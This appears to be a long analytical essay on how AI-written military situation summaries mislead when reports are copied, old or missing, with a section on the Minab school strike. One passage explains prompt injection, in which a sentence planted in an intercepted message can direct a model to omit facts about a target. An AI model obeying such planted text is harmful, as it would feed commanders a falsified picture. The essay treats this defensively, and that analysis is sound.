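| Chatbot's answer | "Pumps of this type can serve uranium enrichment, and the buyer may have links to a nuclear program." | That the manifest describes ordinary industrial goods |
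| Standard report | "The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons program." | The pumps, the "may", and the fact that software drew the conclusion |

A person reading the manifest could object that vacuum pumps have many uses, and someone reading the chatbot's answer could ask what the links to the buyer were. The finished report is worded more confidently than either, but it gives the officer who receives it no details to question.

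The standard format of an intelligence report used to be some evidence, though weak, of the work behind it, because a trained analyst had to write the report and colleagues had often read it. Software can now put any text into that format in seconds, so an officer can no longer infer the work from the format. Nor can an officer infer it from the crisp staff prose of a situation summary.

Press accounts also changed a detail of the episode. The Hindustan Times, which follows CNN's wording closely, reported that the chatbot combined the open and secret sources itself. The Indian Express reported that the analyst gave it the combined material. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an analyst who chose the documents could list them, whereas documents the software retrieved could be identified only from its log.

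A warning can also be on file without reaching the person who needs it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Grading the source and the content

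Since the 1940s, intelligence staffs have been able to record such doubts with the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. *Intelligence source and information reliability* describes the US Army version, in which the letters run from A, for a source with a history of complete reliability, to E, for one with a history of invalid information. F means that nobody knows enough about the source to judge it, so an F source may be excellent. For content, 1 means that independent sources have confirmed it, and 2 means that it is probably true. On NATO's scale, 5 means that the content is improbable, and 6 means that nobody can judge its truth.

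In an Admiralty Code grade, the letter depends on the source's past record and the number on the particular report. pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* gives the example of B2, which marks a source with a strong record and a claim that fits other reporting but lacks independent confirmation. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, points out that analysts can also use the grades to compare accounts of one observation that arrive weeks or months apart. This is useful to a headquarters whose links deliver reports out of order.

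Software that merged the two grades into one confidence score would lose information. If a scout with an excellent record reports tanks crossing a marsh that every map marks as impassable, the report is graded A5. An anonymous caller's report that repeats what three patrols have already confirmed might be graded F1. A single score could put both reports in the middle, although the commander should check the marsh at once and has little to gain from the caller.

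A language model that summarises reports is not a source in this sense, because it has observed nothing. Its summary should carry over the grade of each report it uses. A conclusion the model adds, such as the purpose of a cargo, has no grade until an analyst examines it.

### Five facts behind a statement

A summary needs to keep each claim linked to five facts: who made the observation, how, when, what route the report took, and whether the observer saw the thing or inferred it. The table lists these facts for the brigade, where battalion C reported ten tanks at 10:00 and battalion A reported ten tanks at the same place at 10:20.

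| | C's report | A's report, if relayed | A's report, if its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | C's scouts | C's scouts | A's scouts |
| Means | Binoculars | Binoculars | Drone camera |
| Observation time | 09:58 | 09:58 | 10:20 |
| Route | C to brigade | C to A to brigade | A to brigade |
| Seen or inferred | Ten tanks seen | Ten tanks seen | Eight tanks seen, two inferred from tracks |

Without the facts in the table, the two possible versions of A's report could look identical.

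Separating observation from inference takes care, because people merge the two without noticing. A scout who hears engines behind a ridge and reports "tanks" has inferred the type of vehicle. In the ship episode, the manifest could be read directly, but the link to a weapons program was inferred from it.

Someone has to record the five facts when the report is first made, because no later step can recover them reliably. Kumar's tweet-based disaster reports showed this for the issuing authority. Ordinary code should then keep the facts with the text. If the language model returns only the identifier of each report it used, the software can look up the observer and the time, so the model cannot garble them. When abbreviated, the five facts take fewer than thirty characters, which even a very slow link can usually carry.

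### One sighting counted twice

Circular reporting does its harm through the arithmetic of evidence. Suppose the brigade's intelligence officer begins the morning thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that tanks are at the crossroads. That is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that scouts report tanks in 80 per cent of cases when tanks are present, and in 20 per cent of cases when they are not. A report is then four times as likely if the tanks are there. This figure is its likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

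new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

C's report raises the odds from 1/4 to 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50 per cent. If A's scouts saw the tanks themselves, the officer can multiply again to get 1 × 4 = 4, or 80 per cent. But if A only relayed C's message, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 50 per cent. An officer or a program that counts it anyway will get 80 per cent. Counting a third copy would raise the figure to 94 per cent, even though all three reports come from the same scout.

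The second multiplication is valid only if the two reports are independent given the truth, meaning that a mistake by C does not make the same mistake by A more likely. Independence can fail even if neither unit relayed the other's report, since A's scouts may have heard C on the radio, gone looking for tanks and seen what they expected.

Often nobody knows which case applies. Suppose there is an even chance that A is a relay, and that a relay always passes the message on. A's report would arrive 90 per cent of the time if the tanks were there (half of 100 plus half of 80) and 60 per cent of the time if they were not (half of 100 plus half of 20). The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the probability that the tanks are there is 60 per cent. This is closer to 50 than to 80 because a relayed copy would arrive whether or not C was right. Asking battalion A whether its own people saw the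 tanks would change the probability to either 50 or 80 per cent.

The Admiralty code has the same weakness. Grade 1 requires independent confirmation, but a program that assigned it to any claim with two matching reports would give that grade to a rumour as soon as someone repeated it.

Readers of the ship story faced this problem in ordinary news coverage. Ynetnews, The Indian Express, Hindustan Times and Outlook India all carried it, but their accounts of the episode come from one CNN report. Someone counting outlets would have thought the evidence several times stronger than it was. CNN's four sources are better evidence than one, but they may have got some of their information from each other or from the same briefing.

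Language models make copies of the same report harder to find. A relayed message used to keep much of its wording, so a clerk might notice the repetition. After two rounds of machine rewriting, "ten tanks at the crossroads" may have become "company-sized armoured element at the road junction", and a search for matching text will miss it. If the software files the 10:30 summary in the same database as the scouts' reports, the 11:00 summary may also cite it as further confirmation. Labelling every machine-written text as derived and excluding it from the count of sources would prevent this.

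### Combining reports of unknown origin

Long before language models, engineers who merged estimates from several sensors had to avoid counting the same measurement twice. Two radar stations that exchange tracks of an aircraft can send each other's measurements back as if they were new. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann addressed this problem in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997) with a method they called covariance intersection.

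Each estimate comes with a variance V, the square of its typical error. For estimates with independent errors, the usual rule adds the inverses:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Two estimates of a column's position, each with a typical error of 100 metres, have variances of 10,000. Their combination has a variance of 5,000 and a typical error of about 71 metres. If the second estimate was a copy of the first, the true error is still 100 metres, and each further exchange makes the stated error smaller and more misleading. Covariance intersection instead gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

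1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software picks the value that minimizes the combined error. For the two equal estimates the result is 10,000 for any w, so a copy does not make the result look more precise than it is. Julier and Uhlmann proved that the combined estimate never understates its error, however the inputs depend on each other, as long as neither input understates its own.

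Covariance intersection can still improve on the individual estimates when they complement each other. If one sensor is accurate to 10 metres north to south and 100 metres east to west, and another has the opposite pattern, the method places the column to within about 14 metres in both directions, compared with the 10 metres the usual rule would give.

The same caution can be applied to the odds at the crossroads by using the weights as powers of the likelihood ratios. With equal weights, the two reports together count for 4^½ × 4^½ = 4, the same as one report, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. This avoids counting one sighting twice if A was a relay. If A's scouts really saw the tanks, it understates the danger by thirty points, which could also lead to deaths. The method is meant for cases where the dependence between reports is unknown, and a record of the route each report took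 is better than any such formula.

The calculation is hard to apply to text for other reasons. A sentence comes without a variance, and few units keep records of how often their scouts are right. The software must also decide whether two reports describe the same tanks, while covariance intersection assumes this is already settled. In the brigade's case, A may have seen a different column, and merging the reports would then hide ten tanks. The summary should still count observers instead of messages, and should mark reports of unknown origin as possibly one sighting.

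### Planted and spoofed reports

The guarantee of covariance intersection depends on honest inputs, and an enemy can supply dishonest ones. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) analyses this problem by applying the OODA loop to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools repeatedly to reach a goal. The loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots. An AI agent takes in sensor data, documents and web pages that an adversary may control, so adversaries "don't have to attack the territory; they can attack the map." Stopping a model from inventing facts is therefore not enough.

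Besides imitating a friendly station or staging a scene for a drone, an enemy can hide instructions in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a sentence in an intercepted message telling it to omit everything about the mill may work as a command. Raghavan and Schneier doubt that today's models can ever be made fully safe against this, because an attacker can imitate each proposed marker for trusted text.

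Their argument is mainly about agents that read the open internet. A brigade's own radio reports are less exposed, because encryption and authentication keep most outsiders from adding to them. A system is more exposed when it also takes in social media, captured papers and intercepted traffic. Even an authenticated message proves only which radio sent it, not who was holding the radio or whether any tanks it reported were real.

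A planted report can mislead for longer when links are poor. With good communications, a call back to C, a drone overhead or a neighbouring unit's report could expose a false report of tanks sent in C's name. An enemy who jams C first prevents the call. The odds should reflect this risk. If deception raises the chance of a tank report when no tanks are there from 20 to 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and the report raises the probability of tanks from 20 to only 33 per cent. Further reports that could come from the same deception should raise it only slightly more.

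American officials expect the problem to grow. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that outsiders probably could not tell his own staff's AI pranks from the real thing. In the same article, a counter-intelligence official warned that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect." Both statements are warnings, not documented cases of false information entering a summary. Bradley also credited closely coordinated intelligence with the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April, which a staff that distrusted every source could not have managed.

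A headquarters can check some claims more carefully than others. It can let software summarise fuel returns in seconds and hold a claim that would launch aircraft until a person has traced it to its source. Raghavan and Schneier argue that a system can be only two of fast, smart and secure, because verifying every input takes time, but that is too strict for a headquarters that can vary its checks in this way.

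### How much of the record to show

Listing the sources for every statement could overwhelm the reader. A summary with twenty statements, each based on five facts, would come with a hundred extra items, not counting any grades. An exhausted officer may skip the notes and miss the warning in them.

The objection holds for what the commander sees, but software can store everything and display only a little of it. In a layered display, the commander's sentence includes only the source details that would change how to read it. One click opens the reports with their grades, and another opens the original messages. The brigade's sentence, "Two battalions report ten enemy tanks at the crossroads", would become "Ten tanks at the crossroads, seen by C's scouts at 09:58; A's report may be a relay." The new version is longer, but the extra words prevent the most likely misreading.

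There is little public evidence on whether commanders under pressure open the lower layers. In the ship episode, the order depended on one claim, about the cargo. People could trace it back once they tried, but they nearly tried too late. So staff who use such a display also need a habit of tracing the claim an order depends on to the original observation before the order goes out.

Random spot checks can show a staff over a week how far to trust the system, but they would probably miss a single false claim in the summary a commander is reading that morning. If one statement in ten has a broken trail to its source, checking five statements at random finds at least one fault 41 per cent of the time, and finding one with 90 per cent confidence takes 22 checks.

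The number of people needed to check a statement depends on what they are checking. One officer can confirm that C's scouts reported ten tanks at 09:58, but several should judge whether a list of cargo points to a weapons program, because judging an argument is harder than finding a message. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters scored 64 analytical reports against criteria based on the US intelligence community's standards for sound reasoning. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, and dependable scores required groups of at least three. US officials told CNN that no single set of standards yet governs how anyone verifies what these tools produce.

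## Old reports and missing reports

Tracing "ten tanks at the crossroads" back to C's scouts at 09:58 shows the brigade who saw the tanks, but not where they are at 10:30. The tanks have had 32 minutes to move, and the battalion best placed to see where they went has been silent since 10:05.

### The age of the newest report

Engineers who study networks of sensors also work with the age of information. The standard treatment is *Real-time status* (2012), in which Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser asked how often a source should send updates. In symbols,

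age at time t = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the latest observation time among the reports that have arrived by time t. The age rises by a minute every minute and drops when a fresher observation comes in. A message that has waited an hour in a queue does not lower it if the reader already has a later sighting.

Suppose a battalion reports its position every T minutes, and each report arrives at once with probability p, whatever happened to the one before. At a random moment, the most recent report went out T/2 minutes ago on average. If the link lost it, the reader has to make do with the previous one, which is T minutes older, and so on back to one that arrived. The average number of losses in that run is (1 − p)/p, so

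average age = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(2 − p)/(2p)

The table applies this to reports sent every five minutes.

| Share of reports that arrive | Average age | Distance a tank covers in that time at 20 km/h | Share of the time the newest report is over 30 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 min | 0.8 km | 0% |
| 75% | 4.2 min | 1.4 km | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 7.5 min | 2.5 km | 1.6% |
| 25% | 17.5 min | 5.8 km | 18% |

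When only a quarter of the reports arrive, their average age is seven times what it was on a perfect link. Real links often do worse, because jamming tends to destroy reports in blocks. If the link carries the first three reports of every hour and loses the other nine, a quarter still arrive, but the average age is 21 minutes and the newest report is over half an hour old for a third of the time. A scout who waits ten minutes before sending each report adds ten minutes to every average age in the table.

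More frequent reports help only while the link can carry them. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser modelled a link that handles messages in order of arrival, with random gaps between messages and random sending times. If a message takes a minute to send on average, the newest report received is on average 11 minutes old when one report is sent every ten minutes, and 3.5 minutes old when one is sent every two minutes. At nine reports every ten minutes, the average age rises again to about 10 minutes because reports queue behind one another. The average age is lowest when the link is busy about 53 per cent of the time. A headquarters that responds to a weak link by demanding more reports may therefore get older ones.

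The survey *Age of Information* (2020) lists later work on transmission errors, message priorities and messages with deadlines. Other research, such as *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018), measures the age of data when somebody acts on it. This measure is more useful to a commander, because the average age over a morning can be low even if a gap in reports means the data is old when the commander makes a decision at 10:30.

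Giving a whole summary a single age can also mislead. If A's scouts saw tanks themselves at 10:20, the newest observation in the brigade's summary is ten minutes old, but the newest one from C's scouts is still 32 minutes old. A fresh fuel return from a third battalion would not make C's reports any newer.

### How far the tanks may have gone

The simplest way to estimate position error from a report's age is to multiply the age by the vehicles' top speed. If tanks that can move at 20 km/h were reported at the crossroads 30 minutes ago, they may now be anywhere within 10 km of it. That circle covers about 314 square kilometres, compared with 79 after 15 minutes, because doubling the age quadruples the area. Rivers, woods and the road network rule out much of the circle.

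The circle gives the limit of where the tanks could be, without indicating which part of it is likely. Scouts who also saw the column's direction and speed allow a better estimate. Suppose they saw it driving north at 15 km/h, and the uncertainty in that speed has a standard deviation of 5 km/h. After half an hour the best guess is 7.5 km to the north, with a standard deviation of

5 km/h × 0.5 h = 2.5 km

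If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the column is within 5 km of that point along the road. The scouts' original error in placing the tanks hardly matters by then, because an error of 100 metres combined with 2.5 km of drift still gives a total error of about 2.5 km.

The 2.5 km figure assumes that a column that was slower than expected stays slower. If its speed varies independently from one ten-minute stretch to the next, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is about 1.4 km. Neither figure holds if the column turns off at the first junction, so the estimate needs to be shown with the 10 km circle.

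### Facts that age at different rates

A 30-minute-old report of a moving column is close to useless for aiming artillery, while a 30-minute-old report of an intact bridge is nearly as good as new. One way to express the difference is a half-life, the time after which a fact has an even chance of no longer being true. If the risk of change is constant, the chance that a fact with half-life h still holds after time t is

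2^(−t/h)

The half-lives below are invented.

| Fact in the summary | Half-life | Chance it holds after 30 minutes | After 6 hours | Age at which the chance falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is intact | 30 days | over 99.9% | 99% | 4½ days |
| The enemy intends to attack at dawn | 6 hours | 94% | 50% | 55 minutes |
| The column is halted at the crossroads | 1 hour | 71% | 2% | 9 minutes |

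A rule that flagged every report older than 30 minutes would flag the bridge report needlessly but not a 25-minute-old report of the column, even though the column report has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

Half-lives also change. Once enemy aircraft start attacking bridges, yesterday's report on a bridge becomes doubtful, even if it was reliable a few hours earlier. Reports of intentions are even harder to keep current, because an enemy commander can cancel an attack with one call while every tank stays where it is. A new sighting of the same tanks therefore confirms the column's position but not its plan.

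Records of permanent structures also go out of date. If one site in a hundred changes its use each year, about ten in a hundred will have changed after ten years. The yearly rate is a guess, but the example shows how a long list of old records can contain many errors even when each record is probably correct.

### When reports of different ages disagree

An old report can also seem to contradict a newer one. Suppose a drone reports ten tanks 8 km north of the crossroads at 10:25. An officer who has both observation times can work out that a column driving at about 18 km/h would fit both sightings. Without the times, the database holds two positions for ten tanks, and a model may choose one position or report twenty tanks.

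In a 2007 experiment at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one team of six people took the different roles in a simulated global strike mission while researchers varied the consistency, timeliness and relevance of the data. *Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control* (Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that consistency had the most effect on the accuracy of decisions, both by itself and in interaction with timeliness. Participants also reported more mental demand and time pressure when the data were less consistent, and more frustration when the data were less timely.

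The laboratory called the results preliminary. The experiment used only one team, so it can't separate the effect of the data from that team's habits. It justifies running a larger experiment more than it justifies setting age limits for data. The result is still plausible, because people can allow for a picture that is uniformly half an hour old more easily than for one that mixes data of different ages without marking them.

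### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

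The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The main US intelligence database continued to list the site as a Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to that database.

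At the time of the strike, the record was at least nine years out of date. The correction existed but did not reach the people choosing targets, which had the same effect as a lost message even though no enemy had jammed communications.

The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Faster processing does not update old observations, so a target list compiled in five minutes from a nine-year-old record still describes the target as it was nine years ago.

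Accounts differ on whether anybody had a warning. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform showed alerts that some records needed re-checking, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays this account, in which analysts had refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense if information about mobile targets goes out of date fastest, but it is dangerous when unverified fixed sites still go on the strike list.

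Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry gave Bloomberg a different account. They said some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that reviews the intelligence behind a target again. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while staff relied on another, but no official has confirmed that.

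NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and the soccer pitch had appeared. Officials may have had poorer images than the commercial ones, or may not have recognised what they saw.

Bloomberg's sources also pointed to staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Whether a review would have caught the error is unknown.

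The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on an Iranian girls' school. In March, Reuters reported that two sources blamed outdated data (*US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, The Straits Times). President Trump had first blamed Iran without evidence, then said he would accept the inquiry's results. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House maintains that the US does not target civilians. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий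 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, still described the causes as unstated.

None of this reporting shows that a language model caused the strike. The "over-reliance on artificial intelligence" in the officials' accounts refers to Maven as a whole, which combines more than 150 data inputs. According to Defense One, Claude helps coordinate Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. The outlet's analysis blamed a process that chose targets faster than people could validate them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) also notes that the evidence does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack the school. A language model or a clerk summarising the database would have faithfully repeated the old classification.

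### What a unit's silence can reveal

At Minab the newer information was in another system. In the brigade's case nobody has sent any, but C's silence is itself evidence about its situation if units fall silent more often in some situations than in others.

Suppose the intelligence officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that C is under attack. Suppose also that an attack cuts a battalion's link 70 per cent of the time, through jamming or damage, and that the link is down 10 per cent of the time when there is no attack. Bayes' rule gives

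P(attack | silence) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

The silence has a likelihood ratio of 7, so it is stronger evidence than the scouts' report of tanks, which had a ratio of 4.

If C's link is working, the chance of an attack falls to about 8 per cent, because the link stays up 30 per cent of the time during an attack and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. A message from C that it has seen no enemy would lower the chance further. A summary can truthfully read "No contact reported by Battalion C" whether the link is up or down. But when the link is down, the chance of an attack is 64 per cent, and most commanders would want to send a drone at once.

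The length of the silence also matters. If 60 per cent of the outages that attacks cause last longer than 25 minutes, compared with 20 per cent of ordinary faults, the chance of an attack has risen to 84 per cent by 10:30. But counting each missed report as new evidence would be the same error as counting copied reports separately in circular reporting. After two missed reports, the officer would multiply the odds by 7 twice and get 92 per cent, even though a link that is down at 10:10 is usually still down at 10:15 for the same reason.

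Silence can also be weaker evidence of an attack when something else could explain it. If a storm raises the ordinary failure rate to 50 per cent, silence raises the chance of an attack only from 20 to 26 per cent. If C has orders to stay off the radio until noon, its silence before then barely changes that chance. When every battalion goes quiet in the same minute, a failed relay or satellite link is a more likely explanation than simultaneous attacks, although an enemy may have caused the failure.

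The calculation is weakest in its inputs, because few headquarters know how often their links fail in peace and under attack, though exercise logs could supply rough rates. Without those rates, people rely on their impressions of the silent unit, which can be unfair. Ockerman and colleagues cite research on teams that work at a distance, which found that people tended to assume a nearby colleague who did not return a call was busy, but a distant one was unreliable. They add that a distant colleague's overload often "comes across simply as silence". An officer who thinks of C as the battalion that always reports late has in effect raised the 10 per cent figure, and should check whether the logs support that.

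### Whether language models notice what is missing

A model can mention C's silence only if it detects the gap. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the easiest version of that skill. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Its F1 score combines the share of listed items that were missing with the share of missing items that the model listed.

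The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 per cent, and none exceeded 40 per cent on the code changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored at least 86 per cent. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh each part of its input, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. Consistent with this, placing a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7 per cent on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they might overlook one silent battalion among twelve.

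Newer models do better on part of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 per cent on poetry and 100 per cent on the number sequences. On code changes it scored 44.7 per cent with prompts based on the original ones and 23.4 per cent with a more generic prompt, largely because it listed thousands of lines that were not missing. Newer models have since overtaken Claude 4 Sonnet, so its exact scores matter less than the finding that success on one kind of document did not carry over to another.

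AbsenceBench supplies the complete original, but a headquarters never has a complete account of the battle to compare its summary with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer case in medicine, where software drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation and a second model checks the draft against the transcript. The study used 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note below the sound one. Guessing would achieve this 50 per cent of the time. Eight checker designs achieved it 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, and 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission.

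Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers did not produce usable detection of omissions. Looking for each fact from the transcript in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of sound notes. People may have less trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors.

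A model that finds a gap in the reports must also decide what the gap means. Reports that never mention the enemy justify "no contact" only if they cover the whole area for the whole period. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this judgement with 2,500 pairs of questions. Each pair used the same question and facts, and only the coverage differed. For example, one list of conference papers might be the official index and the other the top 20 results of a keyword search. If no listed title contains a certain phrase, the index justifies the answer "no such paper", but the search results do not.

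With a plain prompt, all three models wrongly answered "no" more often than they wrongly answered "unknown". When the evidence was insufficient, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an unjustified "no" in 41 per cent of cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 37 per cent and Gemma-4-12B in 76 per cent. Telling the models to choose "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Compared with a prompt that only stated the rule, it reduced Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 27 to 13 per cent but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13 to 31 per cent.

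The wording of the coverage made a far larger difference. The table gives the share of complete-and-partial pairs in which a model got both answers right when the researchers stated the rule and asked it to reason step by step.

| Model | Text states whether the record is complete | Model must infer it from the type of source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99% | 6% |
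| Qwen3.5-9B | 95% | 9% |

A model can therefore usually tell a complete record from a partial one if the text states which it is, as in "these are all of today's reports from C" or "these are some of today's reports from C". If it has to guess from how the source looks, it usually treats the record as complete. When the researchers gave Haiku only part of the list from real conference proceedings, with the same prompt, it correctly answered "unknown" in 28 per cent of cases. All three models are small, as an edge model would be, and the tests used material such as student records and drug labels instead of field reports. Larger models may do better.

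Software that can run its own searches should also look where the evidence would be before it reports that nothing happened. *GroundEval* (2026) tests this. A program asked whether anybody wrote a review after an incident earns little credit for a correct "no" unless its log shows that it searched the expected records. By the same standard, before reporting "no contact", a program would have to search C's message log, not just the reports that matched a query about the enemy.

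Even a model that notices the gap may not mention it in its answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models could recognise that a question lacked essential information and still give a definite answer. An officer who sees C's silence mentioned in a model's working notes therefore cannot assume that the commander's summary mentions it too.

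## What a summary should do when a link weakens, fails and returns

Because a language model often overlooks a gap in the reports, another part of the system has to track battalion C's silence. Ordinary code can do this using only the times when C's reports were due and when they arrived. The code can determine the state of the link before the model writes anything, and the model's text then has to be consistent with that state.

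### Four states and what triggers them

Suppose each battalion reports every five minutes while its link works. The software tracks the state of each battalion's link separately, because the brigade may hear Battalion A clearly while Battalion C is silent, and a single status light for the whole network would hide the difference. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| State of C | Trigger | What the summary does with C's facts | Line the reader sees |
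|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | The last three reports arrived on time | Keeps them in the present tense | "C reporting normally, last heard 10:00." |
| Intermittent | One or two reports are missing | Keeps them, marks each with its observation time, and estimates how far moving units may have gone | "C reporting irregularly, last heard 10:05." |
| Lost | Three reports in a row are missing | Puts them in the past tense, gives the limit of possible movement, and withdraws "no contact" and any claim about enemy intentions | "Nothing from C since 10:05. Situation in C's area unknown." |
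| Reconnecting | A message arrives after a loss | Keeps the old text, adds new facts by observation time, and corrects the old ones as the backlog comes in | "C back since 11:00, 4 of 12 delayed reports received." |

A sighting remains a true record of what C's scouts saw at 09:58, however long C is silent, but "no contact" is a claim about the present and loses its support when the reports stop.

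The trigger for "lost" is a compromise between speed and false alarms. Suppose a poor but working link loses a fraction q of the reports at random. A false alarm starts whenever a report arrives and the next n are lost, so with 12 reports an hour

false alarms per hour = 12 × (1 − q) × qⁿ

If the link loses a quarter of its reports, a threshold of two missing reports in a row raises a false alarm about every 1.8 hours for each battalion, and a threshold of three raises one about every 7 hours. A threshold of five raises less than one every four days, but nobody would be alerted until C had been silent for 25 minutes. A radio that gets no acknowledgement from C's radio can trigger the change sooner.

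Ship radars use a time limit that varies with the speed of the ship being tracked. Ships broadcast their positions over the automatic identification system. According to its manual, Furuno's FCR-2807 radar marks a ship as lost after 12 seconds without this data if the ship was moving faster than 23 knots, after 60 seconds if it was moving slower than 14 knots, and after 18 minutes if it was at anchor. A headquarters could likewise give a scout platform near the enemy a much shorter limit than a fuel depot. Planned radio silence should not trigger the limit, because no reports are due.

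One message from C should not restore the "connected" state. The message may be an hour old, and on a link that comes and goes, the label would change so often that readers would learn to ignore it.

### Freezing, projecting, fading and blanking

Once C is lost, software can treat the ten tanks in four ways, each of which can mislead the reader.

Freezing leaves the last picture unchanged, so a written summary at 10:30 would still read "Ten tanks hold the crossroads." That was a fair account at 09:58, but a reader will take it as current. Freezing suits information about a bridge, which is unlikely to change in half an hour.

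Projection assumes that the tanks have kept to their last known course, so the summary reads "The tanks are now 7 km north of the crossroads." This helps staff decide where to send a drone. But no one has seen the tanks there, and an artillery officer who mistakes the estimate for a sighting may fire at an empty road. The summary should label the position "estimated" and include the last actual sighting and the limits of the area where the tanks could be.

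Fading means making a symbol paler as its report ages, or adding "possibly" to a sentence. It draws attention away from the tanks just as their whereabouts become less certain, when the staff should be looking for them. A pale symbol can also suggest that the threat is receding.

Blanking removes the tanks when the report passes an age limit, which makes the road look empty. It also removes their last known position, where any search would start. Marine electronics handle lost signals more carefully when a life may depend on them. According to Raymarine's *Lost SART / MOB / EPIRB targets*, a distress beacon that stops transmitting stays on the ship's screen and sets off an alarm. The crew can mark its last known position, keep the beacon on the screen or clear it. Furuno's radar automatically removes an ordinary ship once the user has acknowledged the alert, which is reasonable because the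 ship has probably sailed out of range.

The safest combination for a situation summary is to keep the last sighting with its time, add an estimate on a separate line, and let only a person remove an enemy unit from the record. An error in the estimate then leaves the recorded sighting unchanged.

### What to send over a thin link

An intermittent link still carries some messages, and the order in which C sends them determines what information the brigade receives. The table assumes a link speed of 2,400 bits per second, which is common for long-range high-frequency radio. It also assumes that under jamming the link works for 30 seconds at a time on average, with a constant risk of failure. A message that takes t seconds to send then gets through whole with probability e^(−t/30).

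| Message | Size | Time to send | Chance of getting through whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C here, no enemy seen since 09:55", in code | 20 bytes | 0.07 s | over 99% |
| Contact report | 200 bytes | 0.7 s | 98% |
| Page of prose | 3,000 bytes | 10 s | 72% |
| Small, cropped photograph | 20 kilobytes | 67 s | 11% |
| Full image | 2 megabytes | 1 h 51 min | practically none |

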